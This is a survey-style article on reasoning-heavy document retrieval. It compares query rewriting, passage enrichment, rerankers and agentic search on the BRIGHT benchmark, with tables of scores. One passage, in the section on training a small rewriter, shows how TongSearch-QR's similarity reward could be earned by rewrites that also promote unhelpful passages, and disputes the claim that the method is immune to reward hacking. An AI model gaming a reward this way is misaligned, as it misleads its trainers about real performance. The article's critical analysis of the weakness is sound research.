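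A retriever's rank on BRIGHT is thus weak evidence of how well it will search a company's manuals or a court's decisions, and anyone choosing one should test it on those documents against a good general-purpose model. Shao and colleagues' use of BRIGHT's documents makes their score harder to interpret, but a company knows its own documents in advance and can generate hard training questions from them. In the ReasonIR experiments, adding hard questions to the long ones raised the score for finding similar TheoremQA problems from 24.4 to 31.9.

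## Does rewriting the question or the passages help?

Before the search, a language model can write out the reasoning that connects a question to the passages it needs, so the retriever doesn't have to be trained to infer that connection. The question and the passage then resemble each other enough for an ordinary retriever to match them. T1 does this inside the retriever, but a separate language model can do it for any retriever, including BM25, without retraining. The language model can also work from the passages, describing what someone might use each one for.

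### One question before and after

The question "Why do my logs keep sprouting after I cut them?" shares no distinctive word with the passage on the meristem, the tissue whose cells can divide and develop into any other plant tissue. A language model that reasons about the question first might write, "A cut log still contains living tissue. Cells in the meristem can divide and develop into new shoots."

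Now "meristem", "tissue", "cells", "divide" and "develop" all match. For BM25, most of the gain comes from "meristem", which is probably the rarest of these words. An embedding also moves closer, because the new text resembles a botany textbook.

The idea is older than BRIGHT. In HyDE (Gao and colleagues, 2022), a language model writes a hypothetical document that answers the question, and the system then searches for real documents similar to it. Small errors in the hypothetical document do little harm because nobody reads it, but an error about the subject leads to the wrong passages. If the model attributed the growths on the logs to a fungus, the search would return passages about fungi. According to *Reason to Retrieve* (Zhong, Su and colleagues, 2025), most early work of this kind used short keyword queries, which require less inference.

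### GPT-4's reasoning as the query

Su and colleagues tried the approach on BRIGHT in 2024. They prompted a language model to identify the essential problem, think step by step about what relevant documents should contain, and draft an answer. They then used the resulting text as the query in place of the question.

Searching with an LLM's reasoning about the question raised scores by up to 12.2 points. BM25 gained the most, and with GPT-4's reasoning it beat every neural retriever in the test. Su and colleagues suggest that BM25 can adapt to any kind of query, while the neural retrievers had not been trained on text like this reasoning. Still, no combination of retriever and LLM reached a score of 30.

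The average hides opposite effects. The table shows BM25's scores as Zhong and colleagues report them, with a later reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, for comparison.

| Set | Original question | GPT-4's reasoning | DeepSeek-R1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 18.9 | 53.6 | 57.2 |
| Psychology | 12.5 | 38.7 | 38.1 |
| Pony | 7.9 | 17.6 | 12.4 |
| LeetCode | 24.4 | 19.3 | 22.2 |
| AoPS (competition mathematics) | 6.2 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
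| TheoremQA, similar questions | 10.4 | 19.2 | 26.3 |
| TheoremQA, theorems | 4.9 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
| All 12 sets | 14.5 | 27.0 | 29.2 |

The Biology score nearly triples, but BRIGHT favours rewriting, because a drafted answer that resembles the forum's will share much of its vocabulary with the pages the forum answer links to. The forum threads are also public, and both language models were probably trained on many of them, including the answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from recall rather than inference, and recall wouldn't help with a company's own questions.

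Theorems also become much easier to find, presumably because a page about a theorem usually names it. Retrieval for competition mathematics does not improve noticeably, perhaps because a solution can apply a theorem without naming it. A good rewrite of Mary's cookie puzzle, for example, would mention the pigeonhole principle, but this helps BM25 only if the solution it needs to find mentions the principle too.

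### One long query or several short ones?

Shao and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite queries to different lengths. Every retriever they tested improved as the length limit rose from 64 to 256 tokens. Beyond that, GritLM and Nomic, another single-vector retriever, levelled off, while BM25 and ReasonIR kept improving. GritLM was trained on queries cut off at 256 tokens. Nomic was trained on very long texts, but not on queries that reason through a problem, so a retriever apparently has to learn to use long queries, not just be able to accept them.

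Shao and colleagues also tested splitting a question into parts. They used a standard prompt to have GPT-4 write three search queries, each covering a sub-question that could be answered on its own. Nomic's score on BRIGHT fell from 12.1 to 10.5 and GritLM's from 20.4 to 17.3. Rewriting the question as one long query raised the original scores to 19.0 and 21.9. They conclude that a long, informative query is better than several short ones.

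Zhong and colleagues dispute this with a system called ReDI. It first works out what the user wants, then splits the question into as many sub-questions as it seems to need and adds an explanation to each. The explanation consists of synonyms and related terms for BM25, or short prose that puts the sub-question in context for an embedding model. ReDI then searches with each sub-question and its explanation, and adds up each passage's scores.

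The table separates these steps, with DeepSeek-R1 writing all the text. SBERT is a small single-vector retriever.

| Query | BM25 | SBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 14.5 | 14.9 |
| One long rewrite | 29.2 | 18.9 |
| Sub-questions alone | 21.3 | 21.0 |
| Sub-questions with explanations | 31.9 | 22.1 |

The two papers largely agree on BM25. Bare sub-questions do much worse than a long rewrite, and explanations supply the words they lack. But with SBERT, bare sub-questions beat both the original question and the long rewrite, so a lack of explanations can't be the whole reason bare sub-questions hurt Nomic and GritLM. Asking for exactly three sub-questions can't be the whole reason either, since SBERT still scored 19.0 when ReDI had to produce exactly three with explanations. The standard prompt may have produced worse sub-questions because it didn't ask the model to reason about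 what the user needed.

ReDI's several searches are also less different from a single search than they sound. SBERT's score is an inner product, and for two query vectors

q₁ · p + q₂ · p = (q₁ + q₂) · p

Adding up each passage's scores therefore gives the same ranking as one search with the sum of the query vectors, so the benefit must come from embedding short texts separately before combining them. When Zhong and colleagues joined the parts into one text, SBERT's score dropped sharply, while BM25's stayed about the same. Adding scores also favours passages that are moderately close to many sub-questions, and doesn't ensure that each sub-question gets a passage of its own.

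The best form of rewritten query depends on the retriever. With ReasonIR, which was trained on long queries, ReDI scored 30.7, while two systems that write a single long text scored 31.8 and 32.2. ReDI's lead with BM25 also depends partly on settings. Its eight-billion-parameter model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, scored 30.8 when the setting for how much a repeated query word counts had the best value found on BRIGHT. At a less favourable value, it scored 28.6, slightly below DeepSeek-R1's long rewrite.

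### Training a small model to rewrite

A system that answers with a small model is unlikely to call a much larger one just to phrase its searches. For *TongSearch-QR*, Qin, Bai and colleagues (2025) therefore used reinforcement learning to train models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to rewrite queries.

For each training question, the model writes 16 versions. A fixed embedding model then measures how much closer each version q′ is than the original question q to texts known to be helpful. The reward is the average over these texts d of

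cos(q′, d) − cos(q, d)

If a rewrite raises the similarity to the only helpful text from 0.55 to 0.70, its reward is 0.15. Training makes rewrites more likely if their reward is above the average for the 16 rewrites, and makes the others less likely.

Unlike a reward based on ranking, this reward doesn't require a document collection to search. But it ignores how other passages score. If the same rewrite raises an unhelpful passage's score from 0.50 to 0.75, that passage overtakes the helpful one and the model still earns 0.15. Qin and colleagues describe the method as immune to reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing what its trainers want. They argue that it doesn't score intermediate steps, but that doesn't address this case.

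In the main training set, the helpful texts were answers that StackExchange users had accepted for about 30,000 questions, so the model was learning to draft something like the accepted answer. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate these answers word for word, it scored only 12.8 on BRIGHT with BM25, less than BM25 scores with the original questions. With reinforcement learning on the same data, it scored 24.6. Forum answers contain unhelpful material such as links to pictures, which a model trained to copy them learns to reproduce.

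The seven-billion-parameter model scored 27.9 with BM25, ahead of GPT-4o at 26.5 and behind DeepSeek-R1 at 29.6. With ReasonIR it scored 31.9, two points more than GPT-4's rewrites. Its training questions came from 17 forums, including six of the seven used to build BRIGHT, which gave it somewhat of an advantage over the general-purpose models. In 2025, though, a model of this size cost about $0.10 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-4o.

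### Writing down what a passage is for

Rewriting each question makes the user wait for a language model. *EnrichIndex* (Chen, Wolfson and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the model on the passages, when the system builds its index. For each passage, GPT-4o mini writes a summary, a description of the passage's purpose and up to 20 questions with answers, all in everyday language. The retriever compares the user's question with the original text and each of the three additions, then scores the passage by a weighted sum of the four similarities.

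One BRIGHT question is about depth perception, but its gold passage never uses that term. The text added to the passage includes the term, along with phrases such as "far away", and the passage rose from rank 67 to rank 7.

SPIKE, as Wei and colleagues describe it, similarly generates hypothetical situations in which someone would search for the document. Descriptions of similar passages can be just as hard to tell apart as the passages, so representation sharpening, another method they cover, writes queries that bring out how a document differs from others.

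Chen and colleagues tested enrichment with and without GPT-4's rewritten questions. The scores are averages over BM25, three small embedding models and their combinations with BM25.

| | StackExchange | Coding | Theorem-based | All of BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 18.9 | 11.9 | 6.0 | 14.1 |
| Enriched passages | 20.0 | 14.8 | 7.2 | 15.5 |
| Rewritten questions | 29.1 | 12.1 | 11.7 | 21.2 |
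| Both | 30.1 | 15.6 | 13.8 | 23.0 |

Rewriting the question adds 7.1 points, and enriching the passages adds 1.4. Rewriting probably helps more because the question is known and only one connection has to be made, whereas a passage has many possible uses and its description is written before the question is known. The description of purpose helped the embedding models most, which fits this explanation. In coding, however, a plain description adds a lot because programs contain little ordinary language, while reasoning about the question adds almost nothing. Enrichment slightly lowered the score of BM25 on its own, from 13.2 to 12.4.

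The two approaches also require very different amounts of computation. ReDI's small model took 8.5 seconds to prepare a question, and the BM25 search that followed took 0.14 seconds. Enrichment adds no such wait, but a model must write the additions for every passage in advance. GPT-4's question rewrites averaged about 870 word pieces. If the three additions to a passage total about the same length, enriching BRIGHT's 1,145,164 passages takes as much writing as rewriting over a million questions. Chen and colleagues leave this work out of their efficiency figures and argue that a stable collection spreads it over many searches. That holds for a busy help desk with a few thousand pages of manuals, but not for a large archive that people rarely search.

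### When the rewriter guesses wrong

A model that rewrites the question has to partly solve the problem before it has any evidence. If it picks the wrong theorem or cause, the new query is more precise than the original but searches for the wrong thing.

Weak rewriters make retrieval worse. Zhong and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of three sizes that were not specially trained for the task but could reason before writing.

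| Rewriter | BM25 | SBERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 15.7 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 20.1 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 22.8 | 16.8 |

The two smaller models lowered SBERT's score, but all three models raised BM25's, perhaps because a few useful words can raise the right passage's BM25 rank even if the rest of the text is useless, whereas bad sentences change the whole SBERT embedding.

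Rewriting the question can also make answers worse. In the exam experiments by Shao and colleagues, the model that answered the questions also rewrote them. On MMLU, this raised accuracy by less than a point with each retriever. On the harder GPQA, it lowered accuracy with all three embedding retrievers: from 38.4% to 35.4% with ReasonIR, from 32.3% to 30.8% with GritLM, and from 36.4% to 31.3% with Contriever, the last no better than answering without passages. On a 198-question exam, these drops are 3 to 10 questions, so chance may have played a part. With a commercial search engine, the same rewrites raised accuracy from 33.8% to 36.4%. Shao and colleagues suspect that the seven-billion-parameter model couldn't write good queries for such difficult questions.

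Even a strong rewriter can also make retrieval worse. GPT-4's reasoning lowered ReasonIR's score from 14.7 to 7.4 on competition mathematics and from 35.0 to 31.5 on LeetCode. GPT-4 may have chosen the wrong technique, or it may have described the right one in words that the solved problems don't use. These experiments report averages over all questions, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations. Measuring the harm from wrong guesses would require checking each draft answer and comparing retrieval for the correct and incorrect ones.

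Rewriting should therefore help answers most when the model can tell what kind of information it needs but doesn't have it. For example, a language model can work out that a Pony program needs a loop and an array without knowing the syntax for either, which it can look up in the manual. A model that can name a famous theorem probably already knows what it states, so finding the page adds little. If the model has no idea which theorem applies, the rewrite can't help the search. Some systems reduce this risk by revising the rewrite after reading the first results.

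Enrichment also has an advantage over question rewriting when passages use vocabulary the rewriter has never encountered, because the enriching model reads the passage before it writes. Chen and colleagues tested this on three collections of database tables, many with cryptic technical column names. For a question about a stock's last traded value, enrichment moved the correct table, SECURITY, from rank 36 to rank 2, though none of its column names appeared in the question. Across the collections, rewriting the questions with GPT-4o mini raised the average nDCG@10 only from 43.3 to 43.7, while enriching the tables raised it to 50.5.

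## What do rerankers add, and what can they not repair?

A reranker works after the search, so it can use the retrieved passages, whereas rewriting a query requires guessing what the helpful passages contain. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Rank1*, argue that this makes reranking a better stage for reasoning than query rewriting.

### Three ways to reorder a list

A pointwise reranker scores one passage at a time, usually by the probability that a language model calls it relevant by answering "true" and not "false":

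R = exp(z_true) / ( exp(z_true) + exp(z_false) )

Here z_true and z_false are the model's raw scores for the two words. If they are 2 and 1, R is 0.73. The passages don't affect one another's scores, so a system can score them in parallel.

A listwise reranker receives many passages at once, commonly 20, and writes out their order. To cover 100 candidates, it works through overlapping windows, usually from the bottom of the list upwards. If each window starts 10 places above the previous one, this takes nine sequential calls. A gold passage at rank 100 must be ranked in the top half of eight windows before it can be ranked first overall.

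A setwise reranker picks the most relevant passage from a small set, often of five. A sorting procedure then builds the ranking from many such picks. Setwise and listwise rerankers can compare passages directly, whereas a pointwise reranker scores each passage separately, so passages can be compared only by their scores.

### What two separate vectors miss

One of Rank1's training examples pairs the question of whether snow leopards change colour with a passage describing fur whose base colour "varies from smoky gray to yellowish tan". Separately computed embeddings of the two texts would probably be close together, since both are about the colour of snow leopards. According to the written reasoning in the example, "varies" probably describes differences between animals and not a change in any one of them, so the passage does not answer the question. An embedding of the passage computed before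 the question is known is unlikely to preserve that distinction.

Mary's cookie puzzle needs the same kind of comparison. A model that reads both problems together can check whether the same step solves both.

Processing the texts together makes such inferences possible but doesn't guarantee them. On NevIR, a test of whether models handle negation, the pointwise reranker RankLLaMA-13B was right on 43.2% of pairs and Rank1-32B on 70.1%.

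### From harm to help on BRIGHT

When BRIGHT appeared in 2024, the standard kind of reranker made rankings on the benchmark worse. Su and colleagues tested MiniLM, a small pointwise model trained on web searches from MS MARCO, and two general-purpose language models that ordered the whole list in one prompt. The scores are average nDCG@10.

| Reranker | Candidates | BM25's list | Google embedding model's list |
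|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 14.3 | 19.5 |
| MiniLM | 10 | 13.1 | 16.0 |
| MiniLM | 100 | 8.3 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 1.0 | 10 | 15.7 | 20.1 |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 17.4 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 17.0 | 22.6 |

With 10 candidates, a reranker can only reorder the top ten passages, which limits how much it can worsen the results. With 100, MiniLM could promote any passage that looked like a direct answer to a web search, and BRIGHT's collections contain many unhelpful passages of this kind. GPT-4 could presumably recognise some of the indirect links between queries and relevant passages, but the longer list helped it only when the candidates came from the better retriever.

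Su and colleagues conclude that reranking skills learned on MS MARCO don't transfer to BRIGHT. Later results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. In *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 386,000 MS MARCO examples. BM25 scored 27.0 with queries rewritten by GPT-4, and reranking its candidates with the trained model raised the score to 31.0. RankLLaMA-7B, also trained on MS MARCO, scored 13.9 on nearly the same candidates.

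The two models are about the same size, but the Qwen model is newer and was trained on cleaner labels. It also saw far fewer training examples than RankLLaMA's seven million, so it may have kept more of its general knowledge. The base model clearly matters, because a 1.5-billion-parameter version with identical training lowered the score to 19.0. A reranker for reasoning tasks probably needs enough knowledge to recognise an indirect link between a query and a document, and it can then learn the task format from MS MARCO.

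### Training a reranker to reason

Rank1 was trained by distillation, or imitating a stronger model's output. Weller and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to generate reasoning and a relevance verdict for 635,264 pairs of questions and passages from MS MARCO. R1 classified as relevant about 80% of one group of supposed hard negatives, many of which were probably good passages that nobody had marked. The researchers removed doubtful examples, including those where R1's verdict conflicted with the most reliable labels, and kept 386,336. They then trained Qwen2.5 models to generate similar reasoning before giving a verdict.

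The Rank1 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 27.5, 28.7 and 29.4 on BRIGHT. The gain is small because the candidates, which BM25 retrieved using queries rewritten by GPT-4, already scored 26.5. The effect also varied by task. Rank1-32B raised the score for finding theorems from about 20 to 43.7 but lowered the earth science score from 53.6 to 35.8. The reranker received only the original question, so it may have lacked clues from GPT-4's text that had helped BM25 rank good passages highly.

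Rank-R1 and ReasonRank are trained with reinforcement learning. According to Wei and colleagues, Rank-R1 is a setwise reranker that earns a reward only if it picks the passage labelled as best. Its training needs little labelled data and no written reasoning. ReasonRank is a listwise reranker that first learns a format and reasoning patterns from examples. Its reward then combines several measures of ranking quality and accounts for the need for a good passage to be kept through several windows.

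*Adaptive Retrieval for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the seven-billion-parameter versions of Rank-R1 and ReasonRank on BM25's top 100 results for the original questions. Rank-R1 scored 17.9 and ReasonRank 26.5, while a Qwen reranker with no special training scored 21.2. ReasonRank's lead may come more from its training data than from its reward, because its training questions required inference and Rank-R1's did not. Kim and colleagues also warn that ReasonRank's training data may overlap with BRIGHT.

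### Does the written reasoning help?

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning, because the rerankers also differ in their data, labels or base models. Jedidi and colleagues trained pairs of pointwise rerankers on the same questions, passages and verdicts, but included R1's reasoning for only one of each pair. They also tested the reasoning models with the reasoning switched off, by inserting a sentence saying that the thinking was finished. The scores are for BRIGHT.

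| Parameters | Trained without reasoning | Trained with reasoning | The same, switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 19.0 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| 3 billion | 24.6 | 23.6 | 23.4 |
| 7 billion | 31.0 | 27.8 | 30.8 |

The model not trained to reason did best at every size. Switching off reasoning in the largest reasoning model closed nearly all of the gap. On competition mathematics, however, reasoning helped at all three sizes, though the best score was only 5.9.

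Jedidi and colleagues trace the problem to extreme scores. In one example, the query is how to help a jammed finger, and the passage mentions a splint but mainly compares jammed and broken fingers. The reasoning model generates the description "somewhat relevant", but its final output must be "true" or "false". It outputs "true", and the passage scores 0.999. The model trained without reasoning gives the same passage 0.374, so a passage with full instructions could still score well above it.

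On one web-search test, the non-reasoning model scored 11.4% of passages between 0.1 and 0.9, while the reasoning model scored almost none in that range. The reasoning model was generally better at separating relevant from irrelevant passages than the same model with reasoning switched off, but it ranked them worse. This supports the explanation that extreme scores hurt ranking by hiding differences among the relevant passages. Averaging the scores from eight reasoning attempts restored intermediate values and raised the BRIGHT score from 27.8 to 30.7, but it took eight times the computation and still didn't beat the non-reasoning model.

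These experiments cover only pointwise rerankers with true-or-false labels and at most seven billion parameters. Jedidi and colleagues suggest training on graded labels as one remedy. Wei and colleagues report that ERank does this by outputting whole-number grades, and that its reward depends on the order of the whole list.

A listwise reranker may benefit more from reasoning than one that must turn its reasoning into a separate verdict for each passage. *Re3Rank* (2026) tested a four-billion-parameter listwise model that reordered passages with the help of written reasoning averaging 881 tokens. It reports that this reasoning improved results by 1.43 points over the question alone and by 1.13 points over the question repeated to the same length, so the benefit comes mostly from the text's content rather than its length. However, the model was trained with such reasoning, and one trained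 without it might not need it.

More reasoning isn't necessarily better. When Weller and colleagues forced Rank1 to reason for longer, its results got worse on average. *Stop Overthinking* (2026) gives an example of a listwise reranker that keeps reopening settled decisions, changes the order slightly and then returns to its first choice. The paper trains the model on shorter examples of its own reasoning, and concludes that the excess reasoning uses more computation without improving the ranking.

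### Too many passages with the same score

A simpler reranker can fail for a similar reason. Shao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B, without extra training, to grade each passage from 0 to 5. With only six possible grades, at least 17 of 100 candidates must share one. If the only gold passage and nine others get a 5, and ties are broken at random, the expected nDCG@10 is about 45, even though the model graded the gold passage correctly.

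Shao and colleagues found that such ties were the main weakness of plain rerankers. Ranking by grades alone scored 30.3 on BRIGHT, while adding the BM25 score gave 34.9 and adding the ReasonIR score gave 36.9. The last two results use different candidates, so the gain from adding a retriever's score is between 4.6 and 6.6 points, depending on which candidates produced the 30.3. Either way, it is larger than Rank1's gain from reasoning.

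Besides breaking ties, the added score can move a passage above one with a higher grade. With ReasonIR, the final score is the average of the grade (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1) and the retriever's similarity, so a passage graded 4 overtakes one graded 5 if its similarity is more than 0.2 higher. The retriever also used GPT-4's rewritten question, so its score reflects information that the reranker never received. The weights matter a great deal too. When BM25's much larger scores got the same weight as the grades, the result was 27.1, practically the same as BM25 alone.

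On the same BM25 candidates, the untrained model scored 34.9 and Rank1-32B scored 29.4. The gap is evidence for blending scores, but not clear evidence against reasoning, because Rank1 did not use the BM25 scores. The untrained model's prompts also defined relevance for each kind of task, for example as using "the same mathematical process".

### A standard test that language models did not win

Coarse grades may also help explain a surprising result: the best language models only matched embedding models at ranking passages from TREC-DL 2019, a set of Bing questions with passages that people have graded from 0 to 3. In *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, Benescu and de Jong (2026) had language models, including GPT-5.1, grade the same passages, and compared the resulting rankings with those from embedding models.

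Benescu and de Jong attribute this to the human grades. In a second experiment, GPT-5.1 gave the top grade to 94 passages that people had graded 0, and the researchers judged GPT-5.1 right about 89 of them. One question was about the difference between a McDouble and a double cheeseburger, and the passage began, "One slice of cheese instead of two." People graded it 0, and its similarity to the question is low. If annotators miss relevant passages that don't resemble the question, their grades favour retrievers that miss them too.

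The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. Benescu and de Jong made the corrections themselves and did not rerun the ranking test with them. GPT-5.1 ran in that test with reasoning turned off, and it could give only four grades, which makes ties more likely than with an embedding model, whose scores rarely tie.

Weller and colleagues provide better evidence from the same test. Nobody had graded about 18% of the passages in Rank1-32B's top ten, and standard scoring counts ungraded passages as irrelevant. After the researchers graded them and corrected mistakes, Rank1-32B rose from 66.0 to 80.1, while RankLLaMA-7B rose only from 76.2 to 76.9. They were also grading their own system, but a 14-point change is hard to explain by leniency alone.

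### The ceiling

A reranker only reorders the passages that the first search finds, so it can't recover any that the search missed. Suppose a question has five gold passages and the first search finds three of them, or 60%. A perfect reranker puts those three first and reaches an nDCG@10 of 72. The score is higher than 60 because nDCG gives the top ranks the most weight, but the language model that writes the answer still doesn't get the other two passages.

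Shao and colleagues calculated this ceiling for BRIGHT with lists of 100 candidates.

| Source of the candidates | Recall@100 | nDCG@10 with perfect reranking |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, original question | 37.8 | 47.0 |
| BM25, GPT-4's rewriting | 53.2 | 61.6 |
| ReasonIR, original question | 58.3 | 66.1 |
| ReasonIR, GPT-4's rewriting | 61.6 | 71.8 |

The best real reranker in their experiments scored 36.9 on the candidates in the last row, about 63 points short of a perfect score. It lost 28 of those points because the retriever had missed gold passages, and the other 35 because it ordered the candidates imperfectly. On average, then, rerankers still have more to gain from better ordering than from better candidates. The retriever did much worse on competition mathematics, where it found only 22.1% of the gold passages, so even a perfect reranker would have scored just 27.9.

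Better candidates don't automatically help an existing reranker. Rank1-7B scored 27.5 when reranking candidates from BM25 but 26.1 with candidates from ReasonIR, and ReasonIR alone scored 29.9. Shao and colleagues suspect that Rank1 learned to reject the kind of wrong passage that older retrievers return. ReasonIR and BM25 share only 28.2% of their top 100 results, so many of ReasonIR's wrong passages would differ from those Rank1 learned to reject. It is therefore worth retesting a reranker after replacing its retriever.

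### Letting the reranker widen the list

Some systems add passages during reranking. The simplest method builds a graph beforehand that links each passage to similar ones. After the reranker orders one window, the system adds neighbours of the top passages to the next window. This can find passages that resemble a good result even if they don't resemble the question. But if the top passages are wrong, their neighbours probably are too. Kim and colleagues tested a system of this kind, and it scored 10.1 on BRIGHT, below BM25's 14.5.

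Kim and colleagues' REPAIR uses the reranker's reasoning to choose among the neighbours. For each window, the reranker writes a multi-step plan, then orders the passages. For the question about reusing water that drains from plant pots, one step might be to find out what the water picks up from the soil. The system then selects one step by adding two scores.

The first score is higher if the passages in the window are less similar to the step, which suggests that the list doesn't cover it yet. The second measures how closely ranking passages by that step alone would match the reranker's earlier choices. If passage a has beaten passage b in both windows that contained them, the system puts the probability that a is better at e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.88. A step gets a high second score if it ranks passages in the order these probabilities favour, which is meant to exclude steps that lead away from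 the question.

The system then gathers the next-ranked candidates and neighbours of the top passages, and keeps those closest to the selected step. For the plant question, this could bring in a passage about soluble salts that was too far from the original question to make the first list. REPAIR does this only in the second half of the reranking, when it has enough earlier choices to compare.

Starting from BM25's top 100, REPAIR scored 24.7. Kim and colleagues report a gain of 5.6 points over the best baseline, but that comparison excludes the untrained Qwen reranker, which scored only 3.5 points below REPAIR. When trained on questions that require inference, REPAIR scored 28.3, compared with 26.5 for ReasonRank. Adding passages to the list therefore seems to help by a few points. The new passages still have to be similar to passages already found, so the system cannot retrieve a gold passage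 with no promising neighbours.

Reranker-guided search, by Xu and Chen, goes further. As Wei and colleagues describe it, the reranker's judgements steer the search towards more useful parts of the collection, so the reranker is no longer confined to a fixed list. Other systems write a new query and search again.

### How much computation buys how much

Shao and colleagues estimate a pointwise reranker's computation as

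2 · N · k · (L_q + L_d + L_o)

where N is the number of parameters, k the number of candidates, and the three lengths are those of the question, the passage and the written reasoning in word pieces. For Rank1-7B they use 6.5 billion parameters, 100 candidates and lengths of 128, 300 and 300. That comes to about 946 trillion operations per question, roughly 500 times what ReasonIR needs to embed the question. The reasoning accounts for about two fifths of the total, but for more of the waiting time.

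A better retriever can match the performance of a reranker with far less computation. Wei and colleagues point out that ReasonEmbed-8B, a retriever used on its own, scores 38.1 on BRIGHT, while ReasonRank-32B scores 38.0 with about 1,080 times the computation. The actual difference is larger, because their estimate leaves out the computation needed to generate ReasonRank's text and to rewrite the questions with GPT-4.

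The comparison doesn't show that rerankers are useless, because ReasonRank was reordering candidates from ReasonIR, a much weaker retriever than ReasonEmbed, and no reranker in the survey's comparison was tested on ReasonEmbed's candidates. Reranking can improve a strong retriever. On the medical benchmark R2MED, DIVER-Retriever-4B scores 42.9 alone, 47.8 with the seven-billion-parameter version of the reranker GroupRank, and 52.3 with the 32-billion-parameter version.

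## Can repeated searching make up for a weak retriever?

A system that rewrites the question or reranks the results usually still searches only once. In iterative search, also called agentic search, a language model writes a query, reads the results and repeats this until it has enough information to answer.

*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version, NVIDIA's NeMo Retriever Agent. The model receives the question and the results of a first search, which show it what kind of text the collection contains. It then has three tools, which let it search with any query it writes, write out its reasoning, and submit a final ranked list, which ends the process. If a run breaks off early, for example because the text exceeds the model's length limit, the system merges the result lists it has so far.

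For the question about logs that keep sprouting, the first search might return guides to storing firewood. After reading them, the model could search for "plant tissue that produces new shoots", find the word "meristem" in a result, and search for that. The retriever only has to match each query with passages on the same topic, and the model infers the connection between logs and cell division. Unlike a model that rewrites the question once, this one can correct a wrong guess after reading the results.

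Esfandiarpoor and colleagues tested this on BRIGHT with two retrievers, a small general-purpose one and a larger one trained for reasoning tasks. The scores are nDCG@10.

| Who searches | Weaker retriever | Stronger retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (one search with the question) | 19.6 | 38.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33.9 | 41.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not tested | 50.8 |

Repeated searching by an agent narrowed the gap between the retrievers from 18.7 points to 7.4. But the weaker retriever with an agent still scored below the stronger one without an agent, so switching to the stronger retriever raised the score more than adding an agent did, and it didn't require repeated searches.

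### Retrievers inside an agent

The most detailed test of retrievers inside an agent is BRIGHT-Pro, the re-annotated version of BRIGHT's forum sets that Zhao and colleagues used to re-examine ReasonIR. For each of 739 questions, experts identified the parts that a sound answer needs, 3.7 on average, and rated each part's importance from 1 to 5. Each question has about seven gold passages.

Did Neanderthals need vitamin C in their diet, and when did our ancestors lose the ability to make it? The answer involves the enzyme that completes the vitamin, the broken gene for that enzyme in monkeys, apes and humans, the date of the loss (about 61 to 63 million years ago), and the Neanderthals' place in the same lineage.

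The measure, α-nDCG, works like ordinary nDCG, except that the first gold passage for a part gets that part's full weight, the second gets half of it and the third a quarter.

Zhao and colleagues first ran each retriever alone, with the full question as the query. They then gave ten of the retrievers to GPT-5-mini, which searched three times on each of 175 questions. After each search, it received five passages and wrote an answer. GPT-5 graded each answer against a reference answer based on the gold passages.

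| Retriever | Alone | Agent, 1 search | Agent, 3 searches | Answer quality after 3 searches (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Reasoner-8B | 68.0 | 56.7 | 63.0 | 4.31 |
| DIVER-Retriever-4B | 59.9 | 46.8 | 53.1 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3 embedding model (8B) | 49.5 | 44.1 | 51.8 | 4.10 |
| GTE-Qwen2-7B | 45.5 | 45.9 | 52.7 | 4.23 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 41.0 | 37.1 | 44.9 | 4.11 |
| BM25 | 40.3 | 44.5 | 51.5 | 4.12 |

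BM25's rise from 40.3 to 51.5 doesn't reliably show how much repeated searching adds, because the first figure covers all 739 questions and the top 25 results, while the second covers 175 questions and 15 results. Comparing BM25 with the Qwen3 model is safer. Alone, BM25 is nine points behind, but it catches up after the agent's first search, and the two then improve at about the same rate. BM25 seems to have caught up because GPT-5-mini writes queries with suitable keywords, not because the agent searches repeatedly.

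The model that writes the queries also matters. When Qwen3.5-122B wrote them, BM25 reached only 41.3 after three searches, five points behind the Qwen3 embedding model.

After three searches, the ten retrievers differ much less in answer quality (4.07 to 4.31 on a five-point scale) than in retrieval score (43.5 to 63.0). The agent may need only one passage per part. GPT-5-mini may also have known many of the answers already, although its instructions told it to use only the retrieved evidence. The experiment didn't include a run without searching, so it can't separate these explanations. The five-point scale may also hide real differences between good answers.

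### What each extra search costs

In a second experiment, GPT-5-mini decided when to stop searching. Answer quality then became almost equal across retrievers, and the main difference was how many searches the agent made. With BGE-Reasoner, it averaged 5.1 searches and scored 4.43. With ReasonIR, it scored 4.42 but made 7.2 searches, about 40% more. With BM25, it also scored 4.42, after 5.7 searches.

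Zhao and colleagues combine the two in a single reward,

quality × e^(−0.05 (R − 1))

where R is the number of searches. Each further search lowers the reward by about 5%, so an answer of quality 4.5 is worth 3.68 after five searches and 3.33 after seven. GTE-Qwen2-7B led to the best answers of all (4.51), but because it took 6.7 searches its reward was 3.44, compared with 3.65 for BGE-Reasoner. The 5% is a choice. A hospital might gladly pay for two more searches, and a shopping site might not.

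Repeated searching can take a great deal of time and computation. On ViDoRe v3, a set of searches through business documents, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues found that their agent took 107 seconds per question, compared with 0.67 seconds for a single search. The agent also used about 764,000 input tokens per question, presumably because the model processes its earlier results again at every turn.

Despite its expense, the NVIDIA agent scores lower on BRIGHT than INF-X-Retriever, which has the best score, 63.4, and works by rewriting the question. On ViDoRe v3, however, the agent's retriever scored 64.4 alone, 62.3 as part of INF-X-Retriever, and 69.2 with the agent. Rewriting that suits forum questions apparently lowered the score on business documents, whereas the agent could adapt its queries to what it found.

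### How a search goes wrong
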